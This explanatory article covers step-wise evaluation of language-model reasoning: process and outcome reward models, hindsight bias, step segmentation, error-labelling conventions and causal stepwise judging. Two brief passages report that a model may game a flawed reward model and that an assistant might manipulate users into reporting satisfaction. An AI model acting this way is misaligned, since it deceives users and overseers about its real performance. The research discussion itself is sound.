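# Judging each step of a language model's reasoning by what was known at that step

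## Why a right answer can hide wrong steps

Step-wise evaluation tests large language models by checking each step of their written reasoning as well as the final answer. In a stricter form, whoever checks a step may use only what was known when the model wrote it. The case for checking steps comes mostly from research on training models to do mathematics, while the restriction on what the checker may use is based on much older psychology research into how people judge a decision once they know how it turned out.

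A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. On a problem that takes several moves, a model usually writes out its working, called the trace, before it gives an answer. A step is a unit of the trace that a judge labels on its own, often a line or a sentence. The prefix of a step is the question and every step before it. The model had the prefix, but no later text, when it wrote the step.

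Most tests ignore the reasoning trace and compare only the final answer with a key, which a short program can do when the answers are whole numbers. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the dominant way of evaluating language models. The method takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. But a correct answer does not imply a correct trace, as the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out.

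### Twelve boxes of pens

Twelve boxes hold 8 pens each. Fifteen of the pens are faulty, and the rest go into bags of 9. How many bags are full? Suppose a model writes:

- S1: 12 × 8 = 96.
- S2: 96 − 15 = 83.
- S3: 83 ÷ 8 = 10.375, so the good pens would fill 10 boxes.
- S4: 83 ÷ 9 = 9.2, so 9 full bags.

The answer, 9, is correct, but S2 contains a native error (a mistake in the step itself), because 96 − 15 is 81, not 83. S4 then divides the wrong number correctly, which makes it a carried error (a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake). The division in S3 is correct given 83, but the question isn't about boxes.

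The answer is right by accident, because any count of good pens from 81 to 89 gives nine full bags and the slip of two leaves the count in that range. If 16 pens were faulty, the same slip would change the answer. The correct count would be 80, enough for 8 full bags, but a model that overshoots by two would get 82 and answer 9. The subtraction is equally wrong in both versions, yet final-answer grading gives full marks for the first and zero for the second. A step judge, meaning the person or model that labels each step, should mark S2 wrong both times.

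Language models also reach right answers through wrong steps in practice. Do and colleagues examined model-written solutions to grade-school problems that contained at least one invalid step. When every step was still relevant to the question and coherent with the steps before it, 52% of these flawed solutions ended in the right answer, compared with 24% of the other flawed solutions. These percentages come from about fifty flawed solutions in a sample of 100, written by older models. A grader that checked only final answers would still have passed at least roughly a quarter of the flawed solutions.

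### Grading the outcome and grading the process

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of grading as ways to train a model, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained one version of their model on its own solutions, filtered only by whether the final answer was correct, and another to imitate complete human-written solutions. For each test problem, they sampled 96 solutions and took the most common answer.

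The two versions had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the imitation-trained model. Human annotators then read a sample of the traces that led to correct answers. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's traces and 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. These figures are noisy. The outcome-trained model's figure is 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one annotator is enough. The imitation-trained model's range, 4.8% to 18.0%, overlaps with this.

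In one of the bad traces, the problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model works out that he uses six a day, states that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the right answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues think outcome grading is appropriate when a reliable and complete check of the result exists. A student learning from the solution also needs the steps to be right. They also give a safety reason for counting trace errors separately. Anyone with an answer key can filter out traces that end in a wrong answer, so the remaining errors are in traces that end in a right one. They expect the problem to be worse in other domains than in mathematics, because a bad step in mathematics usually makes the answer wrong. In other domains, bad conduct may raise the score, for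 example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

The same experiments used reward models, which are models that developers train to score the output of another model. An outcome reward model learns from labels on final answers. A process reward model learns from labels on steps. In symbols, following *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), for a question Q and steps s₁, s₂ and so on, a process reward model estimates

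rₜ = P(step t contains no error | Q, s₁, …, sₜ),

and the score of the whole solution is the product r₁ × r₂ × … × r_K, where K is the number of steps. Suppose such a model gave the four pen steps 0.98, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.70 (invented numbers). The product is about 0.02, so the solution ranks near the bottom of any pile, although its answer is correct. The definition also has the information rule built in, since nothing after step t enters the estimate for step t.

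When Uesato and colleagues used reward models to choose among the imitator's samples, the trace error fell from 11.4% to 3.5% with the process reward model and to 4.4% with the outcome reward model. The outcome model was not trained on step labels, yet its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

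In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI researchers (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) then repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. They paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. Their process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples to choose from per question, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a plain majority vote.

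The training sets behind those figures differed in size and selection, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, training smaller models on identical solutions labeled by the large process reward model. Step labels gave better results than whole-solution labels at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large model also gave better results than labels from the answer key. Lightman and colleagues attribute this second difference to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which are labeled correct under the answer key.

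Lightman and colleagues attribute the earlier study's small difference in final answers to scale. In their account, a small amount of process labelling performs about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, and the advantage appears as the step labels accumulate. That seems plausible, but they scored all their reward models by the final answers of the solutions the models picked. The result therefore shows that step labels help to find right answers, but does not measure how many wrong steps remain in the solutions that reach them.

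Later work has mostly tried to avoid the cost of human labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists automated labelling, training with formal verification tools, and an extension to agents (models that act over many steps), where developers have to estimate an action's worth from the task's eventual outcome. Step labels made this way again depend on the outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and rewards a judging model only for predicting whether the whole solution is correct, on the theory that it must learn to check the steps to do so, much as Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model seems to have done. A standing objection to process reward models as training targets is that they are learned from imperfect labels, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model in training can exploit their flaws to raise its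 score without reasoning any better.

The main alternative to a reward model is a critic model, a general language model prompted or trained to assess the trace in words. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, a critic gives reasons for its verdict but takes longer, while a reward model quickly gives a number with no explanation.

### What the ending does to a judge

In both of these early studies, the labelers knew the correct final answer. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's complete solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid favoring one route, but gave labelers the correct final answer because it "can sometimes help labelers resolve their own misunderstandings". That reason is sensible, but the psychology research suggests that giving labelers the answer also has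 a drawback.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. The standard demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and used it to estimate the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. For each of the other four groups, the passage ended with a sentence reporting a different outcome as true, so three of these groups read a false outcome.

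Across six runs of this design, students who read that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than students who weren't told the ending. This held for all 24 reported outcomes, with an average difference of 10.8 percentage points. Students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57.2%, compared with 33.8% among students who weren't told the ending. A false report that the Gurkhas had won also raised the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory, from 21.3% to 38.4%.

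Fischhoff also asked readers to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale, which is perhaps the closest the experiment came to labelling steps. The ending they were given changed which facts seemed to matter. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 with no ending, 5.78 with a British victory and 4.11 with a Gurkha one.

In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and were asked to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points, not significantly less than in the first experiment. This is the troubling result for a test designer, because the easiest remedy for a judge who has read past the step in question is to tell the judge to disregard what came later.

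Replications of that second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's page on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a public atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's paper. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and an average difference between groups of 0.60 standard deviations (d = 0.60). One of the failures, by Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, had 431 participants in Brazil and a pooled effect of only d = 0.12. People may also be better at discounting a known outcome than Fischhoff's students were. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants' average judgment of an outcome fell from 58.85% in hindsight to 49.22% when they were then told to judge in foresight.

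Outcome bias is a different effect, and the evidence for it is firmer. The judge knows the odds but still rates the decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the difference was 0.70.

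Baron and Hershey then asked the last eight participants whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, and those seven showed the bias anyway.

The original study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The 44 participants who said the outcome should not count showed the same bias, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96. Neither study included a group that saw no outcome, so it is unclear how much of the gap is credit for success and how much is blame for failure.

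This probably doesn't carry over very far to someone checking 96 − 15, if the judge does the subtraction, because 83 is wrong whatever the final answer is. But a judge who has seen that the 9 at the bottom matches the key has less reason to do it. The effect should be stronger where a label calls for judgment, as when Lightman and colleagues asked whether a step was reasonable as well as correct. For example, S3 looks like a harmless check to a judge who has read only that far, but like a detour once S4 returns to 83 and makes no use of S3.

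Baron and Hershey acknowledge that an outcome is legitimate evidence when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. A wrong final answer does prove that something went wrong in a calculation, but it does not show where. The judge of a trace can also read all the text before a step, and so has less need to infer from the result what the model had to go on. Do and colleagues give hindsight bias as a reason for causal stepwise evaluation, their procedure in which a model judges each step from the preceding text alone. The experiments above tested people, so we would need separate evidence to know whether a model acting as judge has the same weakness.

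### Two places to put the limit

Baron and Hershey sort information by whether the decision maker, the judge, or both have it. In the pen problem, when the model writes S2, both have the prefix of S2, but only the judge has S3, S4 and the answer key. One way to test reasoning by what was known at the time is therefore to hide those from the judge, who then labels S2 after seeing only the question, S1 and S2. This is called prefix-only judging. In full-trace judging, the judge also sees later steps and usually the final answer. Choosing one method over the other affects only the labels, not the trace.

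Hindsight can also enter through the tested model. A model that receives a complete medical case, including the biopsy, can write a "first impression" that already relies on the biopsy. Restricting what the judge sees can't fix this, because the biopsy is in the question and therefore in every prefix. The remedy is staged disclosure, in which the tester gives the model one part of the case at a time and grades its conclusion before revealing the next.

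## Splitting a chain into steps and defining an error

Before prefix-only judging can begin, researchers must split the trace into steps and define what makes a step wrong. Benchmarks differ on both, so two teams can report very different error rates for the same trace even when they agree on all of its arithmetic.

### Where a step ends

The pen solution is neatly divided into four lines. Lightman and colleagues got similarly clean divisions by training their model to write one step per line before they collected any labels. Testers usually have to find the boundaries afterwards. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping long traces early, sorts the methods into four groups: cutting at every sentence or token, cutting at paragraph breaks, having the model mark the boundaries as it writes, and asking a model to divide the finished text. It finds no consensus on what a step is, though paragraph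 breaks are the most common choice. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also uses paragraph breaks, but says there is little evidence for any particular way of cutting. A logician would probably define a step as a single inference, one conclusion drawn from its premises, but no simple rule can locate inferences in a text.

How a chain is split changes its error rate. Cutting the pen solution by line gives four steps and one native error, a rate of 25%. S3 and S4 each contain a division and then a conclusion about boxes or bags, so cutting by inference gives six steps and a rate of 17%. If the model had written the whole solution as one paragraph, cutting by line would give one step and a rate of 100%.

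*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) split a sample of 100 real traces in two ways and found an average of 111.7 steps per trace when splitting by paragraph and 182.3 when splitting by sentence. The paper classified steps by type of thinking and did not count errors, but if the number of wrong steps stayed the same, splitting by sentence instead of by paragraph would lower the error rate by 39%. The choice also affects scores that multiply step probabilities. If a reward model gave every step 0.99, a trace of average length would score about 0.33 when split by paragraph and 0.16 when split by sentence.

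Paragraph breaks can also fall in the middle of a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases, as Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Jury*. Reward models then give lower scores to sound reasoning because of where it was cut, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). This should matter more in prefix-only judging, where the judge can't read past the cut. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues count a break only when it follows the end of a sentence.

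Models also differ in how they use line breaks, which can distort comparisons between them. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) split the outputs of four models at blank lines and had to exclude from 0% to 14% of the steps, depending on the model. This was partly because its prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, not to leave a blank line between steps.

Having a language model split the solutions makes the steps more even, but the model may also change the text. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, removed all the line breaks and had a model insert new ones. The model changed the wording of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and they discarded any whose final answer had changed. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar benchmark for logic and science, did the same and found changes in under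 1%. These rates are low, but checking final answers misses the changes that matter most here, which remove an error without affecting the answer. If the model corrected 83 to 81 in the pen solution, the answer would still be 9, and the solution would enter the benchmark without its error. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) avoids this by having the model choose only the boundaries and a program split the original text there.

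Rules based on words such as "therefore" take less computation and do fairly well. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared such a rule with human annotators on 350 traces and got a boundary F1 of 0.87, where 1 would mean no missed or extra boundaries. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that 91.5% of its rule's steps matched a language model's segmentation, and that nearly all the mismatches were steps the rule should have divided further. The rule needed a separate list of marker words for each model.

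### Traces that double back

Recent reasoning models write much longer traces, in which they try an approach, express doubt about it and start again. For one 14-billion-parameter model, *TRACES* reports an average of 14 steps per trace on grade-school problems and 469 on AIME, a difficult American school math competition. The AIME steps averaged 28 tokens. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting traces, notes that splitting traces by a fixed rule makes many trivial operations separate steps.

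Retries are hard to split into steps, whatever the step size. Suppose the model had written "96 − 15 = 83. Wait, that should be 81." If this is one step, it contains both a false claim and its correction, and the judge needs a rule for which counts. If it is two steps, the first is wrong and the second is right, and a judge who sees only the prefix labels the first without knowing that a correction follows.

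*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) has a sensible rule for steps that explore an approach. Exploring an approach and dropping it is not an error, but any false statement made along the way is, even if the model later repairs it or never uses it. So if a model rejects a promising approach because of bad algebra, the annotator marks the step with the bad algebra. The advantage is that the label doesn't depend on what the model does next.

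### What to ask of a step

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in the literature into four categories: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. Utility is the broadest and includes relevance. A tester who wants to know whether the reasoning is complete also needs to check coverage, which is not one of their categories.

- Factual support (their groundedness) means that the step is true to the question and to any documents that came with it. A pen solution that started from 14 boxes would lack it.
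- Validity means that the step contains no mistake in logic or calculation, given what came before. S2 is invalid.
- Coherence means that whatever the step relies on has already appeared. If the model had skipped S1 and begun with "96 − 15 = 81", the reader wouldn't know where 96 came from. The step would still be valid, because 96 follows from the question.
- Relevance means that the step bears on the question and helps to answer it. S3, about boxes, does not help.
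- Coverage means that the trace as a whole omits nothing the answer needs. A solution that forgot the faulty pens would fail, even if each of its steps were sound.

A judge can determine whether a step is valid from the prefix alone, since a step can only follow from what precedes it. The prefix is usually enough to check factual support too, though a judge may need a reference book to check a boiling point, but never a later step. Judges of coherence also have all the relevant text, but may still disagree about what needs to be said. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, one group of annotators considered the sentence "A part of something is present in that something" a necessary step and another did not.

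The prefix only partly shows whether a step is relevant. A judge can see that a step is off topic, but can only suspect that later steps won't use it, as with the boxes in S3.

One common way around this is to estimate a step's usefulness by having a model finish the trace from that point many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. The estimate doesn't need the original later steps, but it needs the answer key, which the model didn't have. It also doesn't measure validity. Nearly every competent continuation from S2 would reach 9, so S2 would look like an excellent step. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the label also depends on which model finishes the trace. When two models finished the same 1,000 solutions, the resulting labels agreed on only 79% of the steps.

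A grader can judge coverage only at the end of the trace, because the missing piece might appear in a later step. The exception is a claim that must be justified when it is made, as in a proof. Zheng and colleagues include missing conditions and justifications among the errors their annotators look for.

### Steps after a mistake

S2 is wrong under any rule. S3 and S4 are harder to label because their arithmetic is correct but uses a wrong number. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) labels such steps by their premises, the earlier steps they rely on. A step with no mistake of its own is correct if all its premises are correct. Otherwise it is a carried error ("accumulation error" in the paper).

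A carried error is not a correct step, so any step built on it is also a carried error. But a step that divided 83 by 9 and got 8.2 would be a native error, even though it also inherits an earlier error, because the division itself is wrong.

Most benchmarks use one of three simpler conventions. Under the strict convention, a step is wrong if it contains an error or derives from one. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this convention to olympiad proofs. Under the conditional convention, a step is right if it follows from what precedes it, even if what precedes it is false. Under the first-error-only convention, the judge finds the earliest wrong step and leaves everything after it unlabelled.

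| Step | Type | Strict | Conditional | First error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: 12 × 8 = 96 | Correct | Right | Right | Right |
| S2: 96 − 15 = 83 | Native error | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| S3: 83 ÷ 8 = 10.375, 10 boxes | Carried error | Wrong | Right | No label |
| S4: 83 ÷ 9 = 9.2, 9 bags | Carried error | Wrong | Right | No label |

The error rate among labelled steps is therefore 75%, 25% or 50%, depending on the convention. None of the three conventions has a label for relevance, which is needed to mark S3 as useless.

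A tester who can label native and carried errors separately doesn't have to choose a definition of error in advance. Counting both kinds gives the strict labels, counting only native errors gives the conditional labels, and the earliest native error is the first error. The separate labels can't be recovered from strict labels, which don't show whether S4 contains an error of its own.

The argument for stopping at the first error is that labels on later steps have no clear meaning. Zheng and colleagues call these labels "ambiguous or debatable", and *LSR-Ben* adopts their view. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards every step after the first error. In its example, a model simplifying a true-or-false expression drops a pair of brackets and then evaluates the wrong expression correctly. Those later evaluations are hard to label right or wrong without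 first deciding what the labels are for.

Other benchmarks fall between the conventions. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, is close to the conditional one because an early error does not automatically make the unchanged steps after it wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, passes a step that only restates an earlier error but fails one that uses the error to advance the reasoning. If one step wrongly reports a dog bark and a later step picks an answer because of the bark, both steps are wrong.

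Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, are stricter than the strict convention because they count every step after the first failure as wrong, including any that don't rely on the failed step. They have a model write each step of a proof in both English and Lean, a language that lets software check proofs mechanically. They also tested their models on PRMBench, an older benchmark whose default score treats only the erroneous steps as wrong. A model that followed their instructions perfectly would have lost points under that score, so they scored their models on finding the first error instead.

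For some purposes, it doesn't matter how the steps after an error are labeled. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that, in the ideal case, these labels don't affect a solution's overall score. If that score is a product of step probabilities, a perfect reward model gives the wrong step a probability of zero, so the product is zero whatever follows.

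Steps that correct an earlier error need their own rule. Suppose the pen solution had a fifth step: "Check: 96 − 15 is 81, and 81 ÷ 9 = 9." This step is true but contradicts S2. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' rule would mark it wrong because of its position. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reprints Hard2Verify's judge prompt, which requires a correct step to be consistent with all previous steps, so a judge that applied the prompt literally would also mark the step wrong. Yang and colleagues instead count a step as wrong if it builds on an error (error propagation) and as right if it corrects the error or starts a new approach without errors (error cessation).

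### Which convention to use

The strict convention suits grading proofs. A conclusion that rests on a false lemma is unproved, even if the last few lines follow logically, and readers want to know which claims they can rely on.

Someone debugging a model wants to know where each fault came in, so the conditional convention is better, ideally with carried errors marked separately. Strict labels make the original fault hard to find among the errors that follow from it, and they compound a judge's own mistakes. In *When the Chain Breaks*, 44.48% of the tool's false alarms came from error propagation, in which the tool misjudged a few early steps and then flagged many later ones as well.

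Stopping at the first error can miss the error that determines the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes a physics trace in which the model misreads a height of R as 2R in step 2 and uses 2R from then on. In step 7 it makes a separate mistake about a displacement, and that mistake determines the numerical answer. The first-error label goes to step 2, but a developer who fixed only that step would still get a wrong answer.

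For training data, marking only the first error is a good default when solutions are short. Lightman and colleagues chose this partly to limit cost. Without an answer key, an annotator already has to look for a first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording its position adds little work. It also avoids paying people to settle the disputed labels.

With long traces, it discards every example of a model recovering from a mistake. Yang and colleagues tested three reward models on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. The best model accepted 98% of the solutions without errors and 88% of those in which the solver had made a mistake and corrected it. For the worst model, the rates were 79% and 27%. Whether this drop is a failure depends on what the score is for. If it is meant to judge individual steps, a real mistake should get a low score even when the solution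 deserves to pass.

They then trained a reward model on labels made with their propagation and cessation rules. When choosing among 64 solutions per problem, the model picked a correct one for 81.6% of 500 competition-style problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best reward model. On AIME problems it tied with an older model at 26.7%. It also did best at labelling individual steps, but this is weaker evidence because the test labels presumably follow the same rules as the training labels. The strict convention with an exception for corrections therefore looks like the better source of training data for long traces, though the evidence comes from one team and fairly small models.

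## Judging each step on the text before it

The most direct published form of prefix-only judging is causal stepwise evaluation, or CaSE. Do and colleagues write it as

Eval_a(Step_k | Q, Step_1, …, Step_{k−1}),

where Q is the question, k is the position of the step and a is the quality that the judge has to assess. They call it causal because it follows the order in which a language model writes, so that nothing later can affect the verdict on anything earlier.

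The judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt and needs no special training. For each step, the tester sends it one request per quality and gets a yes or no. Do and colleagues define two qualities. A step is relevant if it is grounded in the question and deals with a necessary part of the solution. It is coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it. This definition of coherence is broader than Lee and Hockenmaier's and overlaps with validity. In their experiments, Do and colleagues also ask whether the step is correct.

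At S2 of the pen problem, the judge sees only this:

- Question: Twelve boxes hold 8 pens each. Fifteen of the pens are faulty, and the rest go into bags of 9. How many bags are full?
- Earlier steps: 12 × 8 = 96.
- Step to judge: 96 − 15 = 83.

A good judge would call S2 relevant, because the faulty pens have to be subtracted, but incorrect. Coherence is harder to judge, since S2 takes its 96 from S1 but 83 doesn't follow from 96 and 15. The final answer of 9 can't have influenced any of these judgments, because the judge hasn't seen it.

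At S3, the judge's input includes the 83 from the earlier steps but not its verdict on S2, because the formula passes on only the steps. The judge must either find the error again or take 83 as given, so the prompt still needs a rule for judging steps that rely on an earlier error.

Do and colleagues give a whole solution a score of 1 for a quality if every step has that quality, and 0 otherwise. The pen solution gets 0 for correctness because of S2. It also gets 0 for relevance if the judge marks S3 irrelevant because of the boxes. Under this rule, a flawless solution gets 0 for a quality if the judge wrongly marks even one step as lacking it.

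### Agreement with expert labels

Do and colleagues built two benchmarks to test how well judges do this. MRa-GSM8K has 100 model-written solutions to grade-school math problems, and MRa-MATH has 100 to competition-style problems. Half of the solutions in each contain a mistake. Six mathematics education experts, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, labelled the steps for relevance and coherence, three on each benchmark. The correctness labels come from the two older datasets that supplied the solutions.

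The baseline for CaSE is full-trace judging, in which the model reads the complete solution and its judgment is sampled eight times. The table gives the full-trace score first and the CaSE score second. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label. Macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' separate scores, each from 0 to 1, so a judge that passes every step scores badly even when most steps are sound. The averages in the table are over relevance, coherence and correctness.

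| Judge | Correctness accuracy, MRa-GSM8K | Average macro-F1, MRa-GSM8K | Average macro-F1, MRa-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.592 → 0.856 | 0.480 → 0.612 | 0.442 → 0.644 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.897 | 0.606 → 0.660 | 0.649 → 0.669 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.632 → 0.874 | 0.574 → 0.617 | 0.559 → 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.722 → 0.929 | 0.715 → 0.754 | 0.731 → 0.728 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.734 → 0.934 | 0.706 → 0.752 | 0.741 → 0.736 |
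| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.747 → 0.929 | 0.715 → 0.759 | 0.709 → 0.737 |
| GPT-4o | 0.903 → 0.927 | 0.746 → 0.766 | 0.732 → 0.742 |

The smallest judge, Phi-3.5-mini, gains the most. GPT-4o gains 0.020 in average macro-F1 on one benchmark and 0.010 on the other, and the two 32-billion-parameter models lose slightly on MRa-MATH. Do and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores, and with 100 solutions per benchmark, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance. All seven judges are much weaker than current models. If the gain keeps shrinking as judges improve, a tester using a frontier model today might gain very little.

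CaSE also helped mainly with correctness, one of the three qualities. Averaged over the seven judges, it raised accuracy on correctness by 0.198 on MRa-GSM8K and 0.172 on MRa-MATH. For relevance and coherence, the average gains in accuracy were between 0.004 and 0.023. The gains in macro-F1 for these two qualities were somewhat larger, at about 0.03, but most of that came from the three smallest judges.

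### Whether hindsight explains the gain

Do and colleagues attribute the difference to hindsight. They say that when a model sees the full trace, later steps influence its judgment of earlier ones, and that small models are more susceptible to this. They may be right, but hindsight should affect judgments of relevance more than checks of arithmetic, and the largest gains are on correctness.

The full-trace baseline differs from CaSE in other ways besides what the judge can see. In the baseline, the judge gives its verdicts on the whole trace at once, while in CaSE it judges one step at a time. The baseline also uses eight samples, and Do and colleagues don't explain how they combined them.

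A judge that labels a whole trace in one reply also has to return the right number of verdicts in the right order. To prevent miscounts, the prompt in *AbductionBench* (2026), which has a model label the direction of reasoning in each step, states the number of steps in capital letters, requires a list of exactly that length and adds, "Count your elements before you reply." If a model skips a step near the start, its later verdicts may be sensible but matched to the wrong steps. Small models are probably worse at this, which would also produce larger gains for small judges from judging steps separately.

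A change in strictness is another possible explanation. A judge can agree more often with human labels just by rejecting fewer steps, without getting better at telling good steps from bad. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) found that GPT-5-mini was too harsh on PRM800K, the set of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. They told the model how far its pass rate fell below the experts' and had it grade again. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, but did not improve when sound and unsound steps were weighted equally. If judging one step at a time makes a model more lenient, some of CaSE's gain could come from that leniency.

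How carried errors were labelled could have a similar effect. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the source of the grade-school solutions, records only the first wrong step of each flawed solution. Do and colleagues don't say how they labelled the steps after it. If they counted those steps as correct, the labels for the pen solution would be right, wrong, right, right. A judge that rejected S2, S3 and S4 would score 50%, while one that rejected only S2 and took 83 as given from S3 onward would score 100%. A judge that reads the whole solution at once may be more likely to reject every step after the mistake.

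The scores also imply conflicting label frequencies. When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, its accuracy and macro-F1 together limit how common the rarer label can be. On MRa-MATH, Qwen3-32B's full-trace correctness scores are 0.840 for accuracy and 0.823 for macro-F1, which are possible together only if the rarer label covers at least 26% of the steps. Its CaSE scores are 0.959 and 0.806, which are possible only if the rarer label covers at most 8%. GPT-4o's scores on the same benchmark also conflict, with one pair requiring at least 24% and the other at most 17%.

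Both methods were supposed to label the same steps. Do and colleagues may have averaged the scores in a way that makes this calculation invalid, such as computing them separately for each solution. Otherwise, they can't have scored the two methods against the same correctness labels. The relevance and coherence scores, which show the smaller gain, are safer evidence because they have no such conflict.

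### What the annotators had seen

Human labels are a good standard for judging without hindsight only if the people who made them had no hindsight either. The annotators who labeled correctness for Zeng and colleagues did have hindsight. Zeng and colleagues automatically marked a solution incorrect if its final answer was wrong. When the answer was right, annotators read the entire solution to decide whether sound reasoning had produced it. They then located the first error, defined as the point where the solution leaves the path to the correct answer.

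The MRa-MATH solutions come from *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024). The dataset contains 83 flawed and 76 sound solutions, all with correct final answers. Undergraduates with a strong mathematical background marked the first error in each flawed solution. Because every final answer is correct, a judge can't identify the flawed solutions by checking the answer, but this doesn't hide the ending from the annotators.

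Do and colleagues report that each expert labelled every step for relevance and coherence under detailed guidelines, but they do not say whether the experts could read ahead. The experts probably saw whole solutions, since showing them one step at a time would have been unusual enough to mention.

This makes the hindsight explanation harder to support. A full-trace judge has the same text as these annotators, so if the ending biased both in the same direction, it should agree with them more often than a prefix-only judge does, but Do and colleagues found the reverse. The higher agreement may still mean that CaSE is a better judge, but it can't show that CaSE is free of a bias that the labels may share.

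It also complicates their finding that flawed solutions were more than twice as likely to reach the right answer if every step was relevant and coherent. One explanation is that a small slip in an otherwise good plan often doesn't change the answer, as in the pen problem. But experts who saw that a solution ended well may have judged its steps more generously, just as knowing who had won the war changed which facts Fischhoff's readers thought mattered. That would create a gap in success rates even if relevance and coherence had no effect on the answer. Having new experts label the same solutions one step at a time, without reading ahead, would help settle this.

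### A cleaner comparison

A fair test of hindsight would keep the number of calls fixed and change only the visible text. Both groups of judges would get one request per step, with the same model, wording and number of samples. One group would see the question and the steps up to the one being judged. The other would also see the rest of the solution. Any consistent difference in their labels would come from the later text or from the longer input. A third group that labels the whole solution in one reply would show how much splitting the task changes the labels.

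The tester should count false alarms and missed errors separately, so that a change in the judges' strictness isn't mistaken for a change in their skill. Showing some judges a false ending would be an even stronger test.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* comes closest to this design. In a side experiment, it used a small version of GPT-5.4 to grade the 200 proofs in Hard2Verify, with one request per step. One version gave the judge the whole solution, and another gave it only the problem and the single step. No version gave it just the prefix.

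Splitting the task into separate requests, with the whole solution still visible, made the judge flag fewer steps. It missed more errors, but the steps it flagged were more often wrong. It needed six passes, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as one call that graded the whole solution. So the number of calls can substantially change a judge's behavior even when it sees the same text. The judge that saw only a single step did worse on both measures, partly because the benchmark counts a step as wrong if it carries forward an earlier error, and a judge can't recognize such an error without the earlier steps.

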